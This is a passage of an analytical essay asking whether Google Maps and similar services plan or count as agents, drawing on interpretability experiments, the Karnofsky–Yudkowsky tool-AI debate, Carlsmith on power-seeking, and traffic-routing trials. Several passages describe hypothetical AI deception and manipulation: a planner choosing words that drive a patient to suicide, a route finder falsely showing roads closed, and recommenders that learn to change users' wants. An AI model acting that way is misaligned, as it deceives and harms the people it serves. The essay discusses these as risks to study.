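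A developer could get better evidence from the service's records. If the language model requested only one route, it didn't use the routing service to compare bars. If it requested three, the developer could rerun the request and change one reply, say from 42 minutes to 75, before the model receives it. If the model then recommends a different bar, and returns to its first choice when the developer restores the 42, its recommendation depends on the predicted journey time. This is the same test as changing a predicted time inside a route finder, and the developer can do it without understanding how the language model works.

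The test won't detect a comparison that takes place entirely inside the language model. To find one, researchers have to examine the numbers the model computes before it produces its output.

### Looking for plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban well. The network was "model-free", meaning its designers hadn't given it a separate model of what each move would do. It might have learned to plan anyway, or it might have just picked up many good rules of thumb.

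They count the network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition is close to the four conditions, and it leaves open how the network makes its predictions.

Bush and colleagues first looked for plans inside the network. For each square of the grid, every layer of the network holds 32 numbers. They trained simple formulas, called probes, to predict from these numbers whether the network would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. They did the same for the network's own movements. The probes did far better than similar formulas given only the board, which suggests that the network already contained information about its future moves.

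When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes they first followed a short route that wouldn't work and then switched to a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait for five moves before acting, the arrows more accurately predicted what it would do.

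The researchers then changed the network's plans. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the network would normally take the short one. While it played, they altered its internal numbers to indicate that it would never step on certain squares of the short route and would step onto the first square of the long one. The network then solved the puzzle by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they altered, compared with 28 to 34 per cent after random changes of similar size. In puzzles with a short and a long route for a box, the changes succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random changes.

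This is stronger evidence than getting a different route by changing an entry in a table of routes, because the researchers marked only the start of the long route and the network worked out the rest. But they altered the plan itself, not a prediction of how well it would turn out. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples in which a better path replaced a bad one. So the network fairly clearly forms plans and acts on them, but it is less clear that it chooses them by comparing their outcomes.

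The result is also relevant to Garfinkel's guess that a network would need far more than eight layers to run simulations internally. This network has only three layers, but it runs through them three times before every move and carries information from one move to the next, so it can do more calculation than an ordinary three-layer network. Sokoban on an eight-by-eight grid is also much simpler than Go.

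### From a puzzle to a language model

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported a similar experiment on a language model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model finished the second line with "rabbit". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", which made sense but didn't rhyme.

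The model had evidently selected an ending early, from more than one available, and written towards it. This is good evidence that language models sometimes select words further ahead than the next one. It doesn't establish that the model predicted what each ending would lead to and compared the results, since it might have selected "rabbit" simply because that word was more strongly associated with the first line.

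Neither experiment shows whether Ask Maps or AI Mode plans. Bush and colleagues knew which squares and moves to look for, and the network's internal numbers lined up with the grid. It is less obvious where to look in a model for a plan for a weekend in Kyoto, and outsiders can't inspect the models inside Google's services. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another game and in another type of network, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment. Planning what to write is also different from planning a trip. A model that chooses a rhyme before writing the line has looked ahead by a few words, but it could use the same skill to write an itinerary without predicting whether the traveller will reach the museum before it closes.

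## If a service plans, is it an agent?

Google Maps plans routes in the loose sense, but it may not be an agent, because it isn't obvious that it has actions or objectives of its own. People concerned about the risks of AI have argued over this example since 2011, because some think software that only gives advice would be much safer than an agent.

### Google Maps as a tool

Karnofsky discussed Google Maps in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on making advanced AI safe. He complained that the institute assumed a very intelligent machine would be an agent. As he understood Google Maps, it considers several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The user can change the settings, print the route or ignore it. He argued that the program isn't trying to maximise anything, so it has no reason to trick the user.

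He described the difference between tools and agents as a difference between two sets of instructions:

- A tool calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data it has. It then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A would lead to and which other actions would do well.
- An agent calculates which action A would maximise P, given the data it has. It then does A.

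On the four-junction map, the tool and the agent would both work out that the drive takes 10 minutes through A and 8 through B. The tool would then display the route through B, and the agent would drive it. The step they share includes all the comparison of routes, so if Karnofsky is right, planning can't be what makes a system an agent.

He thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software. Watson, the program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, acted as an agent when it spoke its answers, but it could instead have listed its best candidates with a score for each.

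Karnofsky also counted Google Search as a tool, but calculating an action and carrying it out are harder to separate when a program ranks things. If a video site calculates that showing video B would get the most clicks, it carries out that action by putting B at the top of the page. A recommender in tool mode would have to display something like "showing you B would make you most likely to click", list the alternatives, and wait for the user to decide what to see.

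### What could go wrong with a tool?

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky answered on behalf of the Singularity Institute. He called Karnofsky's proposal a "planning Oracle" (an oracle is an AI that only answers questions). He worried less about Google Maps than about a system that could plan almost anything, which he and Karnofsky called "Google Maps AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

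Karnofsky had sketched such a program in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). It goes through every possible action, predicts and scores the outcome, and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. He would start with A*, and if that was too slow he would try weighted A*, which guarantees only that the route is within a known factor of the best. If the factor were 1.5, the program could return a 10-minute route when an 8-minute one existed. The user's route therefore depends on how the program searches as well as on what she asked for.

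The method matters more for harder problems. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve any position in 20. A system that improved on human plans would need to invent methods of its own, and we could infer little from "maximise P" about which plans those methods would find.

His other main objection concerns the summary a planner gives its user. A driver can check a route by looking at the map, but the chess program Deep Blue's full explanation for a pawn move would be a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. A more capable planner would have to choose what to tell the user, and it might choose by predicting how she would react. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a forum reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system predicts that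 if it tells her she will certainly die soon, she will kill herself, which would get rid of the disease at no cost, so it tells her that. It only displayed text, but it chose the text for its effect on her.

In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky said that the program could use a fixed procedure to display its plan and answer questions about it, without choosing its words to achieve anything. People would examine the plan, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and carry it out themselves. He couldn't have made sense of a printout of Google Maps's calculations, but the route map let him understand its predictions.

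Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps was too simple to be a good comparison. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people would rate films, blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it made a particular prediction. Karnofsky suspected that the people who built it had good ways of finding out. By then, Yudkowsky worried that they were playing "reference class tennis", in which each side argues from its own favourite comparison.

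Karnofsky has the stronger argument about Google Maps as he described it, because a program that draws its selected route on a map isn't choosing an explanation based on how it will affect the user. Yudkowsky's worry applies more to a service built on a language model, especially if its developers train it to write whatever users respond to best.

A comment on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the critique, explains that the disagreement depends on whether the program predicts what would happen if people carried out an action or what would happen if the program output that action. Suppose the drive through B takes 8 minutes, but the driver dislikes that road. If the program shows her that route, she ignores it and takes a 15-minute road she knows. If it shows her the route through A, she follows it and arrives in 10 minutes. A program that predicts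 what happens if she drives each route will show her B, while one that predicts what happens if it displays each route will show her A.

The program that shows A may serve her better, but it has started to plan its own outputs. It might also predict that she would take the road through B if the screen falsely showed every other road as closed. Karnofsky's reassurance that the program won't trick its user therefore depends on the program predicting what happens when she drives a route, not what happens when it displays one.

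### Do tools tend to become agents?

In Karnofsky and Tallinn, Tallinn suggested that turning Google Maps AGI into an agent would be trivial, since someone would only have to add a loop that repeatedly queried it for the best action and then carried that action out. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably true. He had said earlier that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, and he called doing so "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Engineers have since pursued self-driving cars. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, understands these cars to combine long-range planning like that of Google Maps with short-term predictions about nearby traffic, though he says he hasn't investigated this.

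In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that tools will often be turned into agents because of pressure on the people who build and buy them. Part of this pressure is economic, since people would rather reach their destination without having to drive than get good advice about the route. Keeping a person involved also limits how fast a system can work. If a human supervisor takes up half the time spent on each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program could only double the speed. Supervisors may also get worse at checking, as drivers do when they get used to following satellite navigation.

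Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a mapping service doesn't know whether a new road takes five minutes or nine. A tool that treats its data as fixed can only report that the travel time would be useful to know, while an agent could send one driver down the road to find out. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool.

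This last argument assumes, as Gwern admits, that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also leaves out the harm an agent might do while learning. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of disasters may slow the change. The evidence from Google Maps so far is mixed, since Ask Maps can fill a cart with food but the user still has to complete the order.

One of Gwern's examples shows that a tool can become more like an agent without gaining any new powers. Gwern says that YouTube switched its recommender from predicting the next video to training with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. The recommender still showed videos as before, but its training now rewarded it for the results of its recommendations.

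Gwern doubts that Google Maps was ever merely a tool. It gives directions for people to follow, and when thousands do, traffic changes. If each driver gets the route quickest for her alone, they may all end up slower. Gwern says drivers become "appendages" of the software.

### A website that tells you how to set your heater

A thought experiment from an online forum tests how much this connection to the world matters. Suppose a website does the same calculation as a thermostat. You type in the room's temperature and the setting you want, and it displays "on" or "off". People sometimes say that a thermostat is trying to keep a room warm, but hardly anyone would say that about the website.

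The thermostat and the website do the same calculation, so the calculation can't be what makes the thermostat seem like an agent. The thermostat measures the room's temperature and then changes it. The website's only input is what somebody types. If you typed in 10 degrees on a hot day, it would display "on", and nothing would get warmer.

But suppose a user reads a thermometer every minute, types the number into the website, and follows its instructions. Her room stays as warm as it would with a thermostat. If she then replaces herself with a sensor and a cable, the website becomes a thermostat, although its program hasn't changed. A system can therefore gain or lose its apparent agency because of what people do with its output. Someone who follows Google Maps turn by turn is quite like this user, since her phone reports her position and she follows the directions on the screen.

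The example also shows that agency and planning are separate. A thermostat has a connection to the world but doesn't plan. A route finder on a website plans but can only display the result. A self-driving car has both a connection to the world and the ability to plan, and the heater website has neither.

Alex Flint, in *Feedback is central to agency*, thinks the connection has to run in both directions. On his account, an agent's behaviour depends on the consequences of its own earlier behaviour, in such a way that the agent and its surroundings together move towards some target. He compares three ways to build a self-driving car:

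1. The car follows a fixed list of turns. This involves no feedback, and it works only if nothing unexpected is in the way.
2. The car moves a little to the left whenever another vehicle gets too close on the right. It adapts, as a thermostat does.
3. The car simulates several plans, follows the best one for a few seconds, looks at the road again and makes a new plan.

Printed directions are like the fixed list of turns. Live navigation is more like the car that keeps making new plans, except that a person steers. If the driver misses a turn, the phone detects where she has gone and the program compares routes from there, so she is soon heading for her destination again. By Flint's account, then, the same route finder could be part of something like an agent when she uses it for live navigation, but not when she only prints the route.

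Feedback doesn't require planning, however. Flint's example is a tree, which grows less where something blocks the light, replaces lost limbs, and shifts its roots if the water moves. As far as anyone knows, it does this without searching through possible plans.

Flint also notes that planning inside a feedback loop is difficult because the system's decisions will change the world it simulates. For example, a quiet street may look like the fastest way across town, but if a mapping service recommends it to a thousand drivers, the added traffic could make it slow.

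### Choosing an output for what it will lead to

Carlsmith needs a narrower idea of agency, because he wants to know which systems might seek power as a means to their goals. A thermostat cannot work out that power would be useful. He counts a system as doing "agentic planning" if it uses a model of the world to plan how to achieve its objectives, and then carries out the plan. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. She uses a model of what her actions would cause to choose actions that suit her objectives. A machine qualifies if it works similarly enough that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it follows exactly this procedure.

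Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as an agentic planner, along with MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to plan. He excludes thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill. An agentic planner needn't have goals between tasks, so waiting for a request doesn't rule out Google Maps.

On this definition, a system that writes plans may not be an agentic planner, while a system that can only answer questions may be one. Carlsmith imagines a language model continuing the text "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan". It might write an excellent plan for opening a bakery, but if it wrote those words only because they were likely to come next, it wasn't trying to achieve anything. By contrast, a customer service program might consider three replies to a complaint, predict which would make the customer most likely to renew her subscription, and send that one. This program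 hasn't written a plan, but it has chosen its reply based on the predicted effect.

A route finder is somewhere in between. It compares futures, which the model writing about the bakery may not do. But those futures result from turns the driver might make, and nothing in the map represents what happens when the program displays a route. It seems better to say that the route finder plans on the driver's behalf and is probably not an agentic planner. If we said it pursues an objective because it searches in order to display the fastest route, we would have to say the same of a program that looks through a list in order to display the largest number.

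A search engine that ranks pages by predicted clicks comes closer to planning, because it compares futures that would result from what it displays. But it looks only a few seconds ahead, so Carlsmith might still say this is too unlike planning a trip to San Francisco.

Even an agentic planner isn't necessarily dangerous in the way that concerns Joe Carlsmith in "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" It would also need capabilities that give real power, and what he calls strategic awareness, a model of the world broad enough to represent how it would benefit from gaining power over people. AlphaGo lacks this awareness because it models only the Go board, and a map of roads and travel times is also too narrow to provide it.

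### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is, roughly, an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. The test doesn't require knowing how a system reaches its output.

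Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy. It gets where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. A piece of cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

- heading right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- heading left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

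The mouse therefore heads right. If the probability of finding cheese on the right changed to 0.1, the two totals would swap, and a mouse that had learned about the change would head left. It would also head left if the ice became so slippery that the mouse slid the wrong way three times out of four.

Experiments like these can also show what a system is pursuing. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to changes in the ice. That would show that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

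A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, although the thermostat alone is not. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the policy usually stays fixed after training.

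A route finder with a fixed map fails too. If the road from B to T slows from 3 minutes to 7, the program keeps sending drivers through B. It still plans, because it compares two journeys, but it doesn't adapt.

A route finder with live traffic data would switch to A, but whether this makes it an agent depends on what we count as its action. If its action is the drive, the program has adjusted to a change in the action's effect, so it passes the test. If its action is the display, we need a different test, more like rewiring the heater. Suppose drivers start doing the opposite of what the screen shows, going through A when it displays B. The program should now display A to get them onto B, the faster road. But it will go on displaying B, however good its traffic data, because it doesn't predict how drivers respond to the screen. The company's engineers would presumably notice, so the program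 passes this second test only if we count them as part of it.

In an online summary of *Discovering Agents*, the researchers accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables we choose to describe the system. This makes it hard to give a single answer about Google Maps, but it forces us to say which action we mean.

A recommender that predicts a 0.30 chance of a click for video A and 0.20 for video B will show A. Suppose people then get tired of sensational titles like A's, and its real rate falls to 0.10. A recommender that nobody retrains will keep showing A, but one that retrains itself every night on the day's clicks will lower its prediction for A and soon switch to B. The trained model alone fails the test, but the model and its retraining process together pass. That combination is a more convincing agent than a thermostat with its designers, because nobody has to notice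 the change and redesign anything.

According to one comment on the summary, however, engineers might decide in advance how the score depends on a user's preferences. If so, a change in how people react needn't change the score. We therefore need to know which parts of a recommender learn from its results.

Examining the parts separately can also be misleading. In a common design for reinforcement learning, a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" takes the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the actor as a mere mechanism, the analysis suggests that the system isn't trying to influence its reward, which the researchers consider plainly wrong. A recommender might divide the work similarly, with one network estimating each video's value and a simple rule picking the highest.

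This test does not require planning. The program that polarised simulated readers had learned by trial and error, and it did not compare possible futures when it chose an article. The program and its training together would still count as an agent if the program would have learned to behave differently had readers reacted differently.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) suggests that good adaptation and good models go together. In one of its examples, a doctor treats patients whose diseases the researchers can't observe. The researchers intervene on the diseases, for instance by curing one, and watch how the doctor's treatments change. From those changes alone, they can work out how common the diseases are and whether one causes another. The method is exact if the doctor always adapts perfectly, and in simulations it usually recovered the right causal structure even when the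 doctor made some mistakes. So a system that adapts well to many changes seems to contain much of the information in a causal model, but it might not use that information to compare options.

### Plans as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman understands planning differently. For him, someone who plans to do something has settled on doing it. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to drive to her sister's house on Friday. She stops asking herself whether to go, unless something important changes. She turns down a dinner on Friday evening because it conflicts with the visit. She also starts working out details, such as when to leave and who will feed the cat. Her sister can rely on her to come.

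A route finder doesn't settle anything in this sense. It may keep the same route on the screen for an hour, but only because it hasn't found a better one. The driver is the one who has decided to make the trip and arranged her week around it.

Even so, commitment seems too much to require of every agent. Bratman's view makes sense for people partly because we have little time to think and need to coordinate with others and with our later selves. A program that can compare all its options again in a thousandth of a second has less need to stick to a decision. A chess program might start a new search on every move and still play to win.

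Services that act for their users may need something more like Bratman's plans. If an assistant has booked a table for seven o'clock, it shouldn't recommend a film that ends at eight. An assistant that remembered the booking, ruled out anything that conflicted with it, and worked out when the user should leave would be treating the dinner as settled, although the user could still cancel it.

### Treating software as if it had beliefs and goals

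The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether it is useful to predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals and acted sensibly on them. He called this approach the intentional stance. It works well on Google Maps. If we assume that it "knows" a bridge is closed and "wants" the fastest route, we can predict that it will suggest a detour, even if we know nothing about Dijkstra's algorithm.

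Karnofsky granted that one could find a goal that fitted everything Google Maps does, but objected that the same is true of any set of actions. We could say that a rock wants to stay where it is. The best reply is that saying so doesn't help us predict anything about the rock, whereas "it wants the fastest route" sums up what a route finder will do in millions of cases.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a definition by Laurent Orseau and others that makes this reply more precise. Under this definition, something is an agent if knowing its objective lets us describe its behaviour much more briefly. Kenton and colleagues object that if a system can only do one of two things, its behaviour is already so easy to describe that no objective could shorten the description. They also object that the definition depends only on what a system actually does, so it may wrongly include the rock that happens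 to block a pipe.

The intentional stance has a similar weakness as a test for planning. It works equally well on a program that compares routes and on a table of routes copied from taxi drivers, at least until a road closes and the table is out of date.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead focuses on whether we can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as the beliefs of something solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the solver can't see everything relevant. Even a machine with no outputs can meet this condition, because its "actions" may exist only in the interpretation. By that standard, a system cut off from the world can still be an agent, contrary to what the heater website suggests. The approach also ignores how the machine came about, so the designers and the retraining process are irrelevant.

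### Partial agency

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook sets aside the question of whether such systems are agents and rates them on eight dimensions of agency. His example is a recommender like YouTube's, which engineers have trained by reinforcement learning to increase the time people spend watching.

Crook gives the video recommender high marks for goal-directedness and for structural coherence, meaning that its parts work together. He rates it fairly well on learning and flexibility. He rates its autonomy low to moderate, because it selects videos without supervision but only when somebody visits the site. Its temporal coherence gets a similar mark, because it can carry out a series of actions but has no lasting memory to give it an identity. It does very badly on embodiment and on reflexivity, which is the ability to reflect on one's own goals.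 Crook stresses that these are rough estimates.

He thinks this combination is risky. People tend to recognise agents by their bodies and by their moving without being prompted. But an agent can be hard to deal with partly because of how well it learns and pursues its goals, which we can't see. A runner who meets a growling dog slows down, while someone opening a video site sees no reason to be careful.

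The danger arises when a system is what Crook calls adversarial, meaning that it does better if the user acts against her own considered goals. Suppose she wants to be asleep by eleven. A recommender rewarded for watch time does better if she stays up, and it can learn to keep her watching without representing her bedtime. As the simulations of changing preferences showed, it might even do better by changing what she wants.

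A route finder has no body and runs only when someone makes a request. If it ranks routes by travel time, a route scores well when it gets the driver there soon, which is usually what she wants. If the company added points for routes that pass its advertisers' shops, the driver would have less reason to trust the route finder, even though it would be no more of an agent than before. Whether software has an incentive to mislead users therefore depends on what it is rewarded for and whether users' reactions affect the score, as well as on how much of an agent it is.

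The table applies each account to three simple systems. The route finder has a fixed map and only displays routes, and the recommender retrains itself on users' clicks.

| Account | Thermostat | Route finder | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: calculates the best action and does it | No, it doesn't calculate which action is best | No, it is a tool | Unclear, because displaying a video is its action |
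| Flint: feedback with the world | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carlsmith: agentic planning | No | Probably not | Possibly, if it predicts what its choices lead to |
| Kenton and colleagues: would adapt if its actions had different effects | Only with its designers | Only with its engineers | Yes, with its retraining |
| Bratman: settles what it will do | No | No | No |
| Dennett: useful to treat as having goals | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
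| Crook: a profile on eight dimensions | Slight agency | Partial agency | Partial agency, with strong goal-directedness |

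## Is the planner the program, the service with its users, or the company?

The name "Google Maps" can refer to the program that finds routes, or to the service in operation, including the phones that report traffic speeds and the drivers who follow the directions. It can also refer to what Google, the company, does with the program and the data. A resident who complains that Google Maps has filled her street with cars is probably not using the name for a routing algorithm such as Dijkstra's.

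For a single trip, the program alone can be the planner, because it meets the four conditions when it searches for a route. The driver shares in the planning if she chooses among several routes. Other drivers' phones supply the traffic speeds, but those drivers aren't comparing routes for her. Google's staff built the program but have probably never thought about this trip.

It is less clear who plans the traffic, if anyone does, when thousands of people follow their routes at once.

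### Two roads to the same town

Suppose 1,000 drivers go to the same town every morning, and they can take either of two roads. The old road always takes 60 minutes. The new road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of the drivers who are on it, so it takes 6 minutes with 100 drivers and 60 minutes with all of them. (This adapts an example by the economist Arthur Pigou.)

If a program answers each request with the fastest route, all 1,000 drivers end up on the new road. When 900 drivers are on it, the trip takes 54 minutes, so the program sends the next driver there too. Once all 1,000 are on it, the trip takes 60 minutes, the same as on the old road, so the new road saves them no time.

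If 500 drivers took each road, the new one would take 30 minutes and the old one 60, an average of 45. No other division does better. If x is the share on the new road, then:

average = 60(1 − x) + 60x · x = 60(1 − x + x²)

This is smallest when x is one half.

The even split makes nobody's journey longer than it was when everyone took the new road. But 500 people spend 60 minutes travelling when a 30-minute route is available, and any of them who found out would have a good reason to switch. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) warns that drivers are much less likely to comply with a central system that ignores fairness when assigning routes. The service could send each driver the slow way on alternate days, so that everyone averages 45 minutes.

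### What would a service need in order to plan traffic?

The program that puts everyone on the new road compares two futures for each driver, and all its predictions may be correct. It plans 1,000 trips, but it doesn't plan the morning's traffic, because it never considers dividing the drivers differently. To do that, a service would have to meet the four conditions in another way:

1. Its options would be ways of dividing the drivers between the roads.
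2. It would represent how long each road would take under each division, so it would need to know how roads slow down as they fill up.
3. It would evaluate each division as a whole, for example by the average journey time.
4. Its directions to individual drivers would depend on that evaluation.

A service that planned traffic would also have to predict what drivers do with its directions. If one in five ignores advice to take the old road, the service would have to advise 625 drivers to get 500 onto it. It would then be choosing what to display based on the predicted effects of displaying it, which an ordinary route finder doesn't do. That would make it closer to Carlsmith's agentic planner than a service that only plans trips is.

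However, an ordinary route finder can produce the even split if somebody adds a penalty to the new road. When 500 drivers are on that road, one more adds 0.06 minutes to each of their journeys, or 30 minutes altogether. If the program adds 30 minutes to the new road's travel time when it compares routes, the totals for the two roads are equal at an even split, and the program stops sending everybody the same way. It still compares routes for one driver at a time, so if anybody planned the traffic, it was whoever worked out the penalty.

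### What do routing apps do to traffic?

People who use routing apps do seem to save time. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), a simulation of Salt Lake City, estimated that users save an average of 6.5 per cent of their travel time and 1.7 per cent of their carbon dioxide emissions. Users whom the app moved from their original route to a different one saved 12.5 per cent of their time and 3.4 per cent of their emissions. The simulation used traffic conditions from the Covid-19 pandemic, and its authors expected emissions savings to grow as congestion returned.

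*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated several cities with routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, and varied the share of drivers who followed them from none to all. In every city, and with every service, wider use concentrated the recommended routes on fewer roads. In heavy traffic, wider use made the emissions savings shrink, disappear or turn into increases.

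In other models too, the benefits depend on how many people use the apps. *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation in which traffic flowed best when 30 to 60 per cent of drivers changed their routes in response to an app. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) shows mathematically that general use of the apps can make congestion swing back and forth between highways. For example, if the left-hand of two similar highways is clear, the apps send everyone there, and it fills up while the right-hand one clears. None of these models establishes how often such things happen on real roads.

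*Towards a Socially Optimal Multi-Modal Routing Platform* (2018) reports a test of whether Google Maps spreads drivers out. The researchers sent Google Maps 1,000 requests for the same trip within five minutes, and every request got the same route. They suspected that Google Maps reacts to congestion only after it occurs. The result fits that explanation, but 1,000 requests may have been too few to make a second route worthwhile.

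Traffic can look planned even when nobody planned it. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) models a freeway with smaller roads nearby. When nobody has an app, most drivers stay on the freeway and the smaller roads are quick. As more people use apps, traffic moves onto the smaller roads until, at about 17 per cent usage, all the routes take equally long. This balance results from each driver getting the fastest route available. The service and its users form a feedback loop of the kind Flint describes, but nothing in the loop compares one pattern of traffic with another.

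### Google's trial in ten cities

Several organisations have tried to coordinate drivers deliberately. Wilmink, Jonkers and colleagues (2017) evaluated a field trial in Amsterdam that gave about 20,000 participants route advice meant to take account of other people's travel times as well as their own. *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial* reports that such advice can, in theory, cut total travel time by 10 to 30 per cent. The reduction of a quarter in the two-road example is within that range.

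*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a similar experiment by Google in ten large American cities. In each city, the researchers picked about 100 regularly congested stretches of road and raised the routing program's penalty for using them. The program then preferred another route if one had a similar travel time and similar types of road. For six months, the researchers alternated between days with the higher penalties and days with the normal program. They applied the change to the whole city at once, which makes sense because drivers share the same traffic. If they had rerouted only randomly chosen drivers, the others would also have benefited from the clearer roads, and comparing the two groups would have hidden the effect.

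Under 2 per cent of trips got a different route. The new routes took about 30 seconds longer on average than the fastest ones, according to unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026). Speeds on the targeted stretches typically rose by about 2 per cent, and Los Angeles had the largest gain, about 4.6 per cent. Across all affected roads, including those that received the extra cars, speeds rose by about 0.35 per cent, or 0.14 miles per hour for a car travelling at 40 miles per hour.

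These gains are small, but the researchers changed very few trips, and the overall increase suggests they didn't just move the jams elsewhere. The results appeared in *Nature Cities*, but RedState's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), a partisan and hostile account, points out that outsiders can't check them against the original trip data. The trial also doesn't show how Google Maps normally works. Arora and Kreidieh themselves say optimising routes across a whole system is "not yet present" in the leading navigation products.

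During the trial, people did the planning and the program carried out their plan. The program chose routes as it always does, but with different weights assigned to the roads. The people behind the trial seem to have compared a large change with a small one, predicted what each would lead to, and chosen the small one, which meets all four conditions for planning. One of them, Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, explained that they kept the changes marginal because a large improvement might encourage more people to drive, which would fill the roads again.

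Forum writers had predicted much more ambitious coordination than Google's trial involved. futo expected that a widely used Google Maps would coordinate its answers to different users and so shape a city's traffic, which would be hard to supervise because each user would see only her own directions. Another writer imagined a service that used everything it knew about its users to reduce traffic jams, and learned harmful solutions, such as sending drivers where they had accidents, because it didn't penalize routes on which drivers failed to arrive. futo's point about supervision already applies to Google's trial. Google Maps sent some drivers in San Francisco along Interstate 280 instead of Highway 101, and they couldn't have learned why from the route alone.

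*An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) reports that in simulations, CityNav, a system that uses language models to coordinate vehicles, spread traffic more evenly over New York's road network than Dijkstra's algorithm did.

### Is it pointless to ask whether the whole is an agent?

A commenter responding to Yudkowsky thought that people who argue about whether Google Maps is a tool focus on too small a part of it. The commenter also counted the servers, the traffic sensors, the staff who keep changing the software, the people who collect geographical data, and the users whose clicks influence the next version as parts of Google Maps. The commenter saw all of these as being in something like a continuous conversation, and concluded that it is meaningless to ask whether the whole system is an agent.

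The commenter is right that the software on the phone is only part of the story. But some of the people on this list have organised themselves to act together, while others merely affect each other, and this difference matters for agency. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that firms, courts and states can be agents in their own right, but that the pedestrians who happen to be on a street can't. For List, an agent has to:

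- represent how things are;
- have goals for how things should be;
- be able to act on its goals in the light of what it represents.

Economists explain what firms do by treating them as having goals and choosing sensibly. List argues that if we can't make sense of a group's behaviour without doing this, we have a provisional reason to believe that the group really is an agent. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit (2011) likewise argue that such agents exist over and above their members.

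We gain nothing by treating the 1,000 drivers on the new road as one agent. A single agent would have chosen an average of 45 minutes over 60, and we can explain what happened by what each driver wanted. By contrast, treating Google as an agent helps explain why routes in ten cities changed on some days and not others, because Google was trying to find out whether small diversions would relieve congestion.

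One could reply that a few researchers, some of them from Berkeley and Stanford, were trying to find out, rather than Google, and that may be enough to explain this one trial. But Google has worked on predicting traffic for years and would probably continue if those researchers left. The company's goals seem to explain that more usefully than a list of everyone who has worked on Maps.

The company can be an agent even if its route finder isn't. According to List, navigation devices are among the more specialised AI systems, which have less autonomy than driverless cars, and weaker systems may be best viewed as advanced tools.

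### Can a company plan if none of its parts does?

In Google's trial, individual researchers seem to have done the comparing. But suppose a mapping company gives the two-road problem to four teams:

- One team lists penalties that the company could add to the new road, namely 0, 15 and 30 minutes.
- Another simulates the traffic under any penalty it receives. It reports averages of 60, 48.75 and 45 minutes.
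- A third sorts numbers from lowest to highest, without knowing what they measure.
- The last enters whichever penalty comes first into the routing program.

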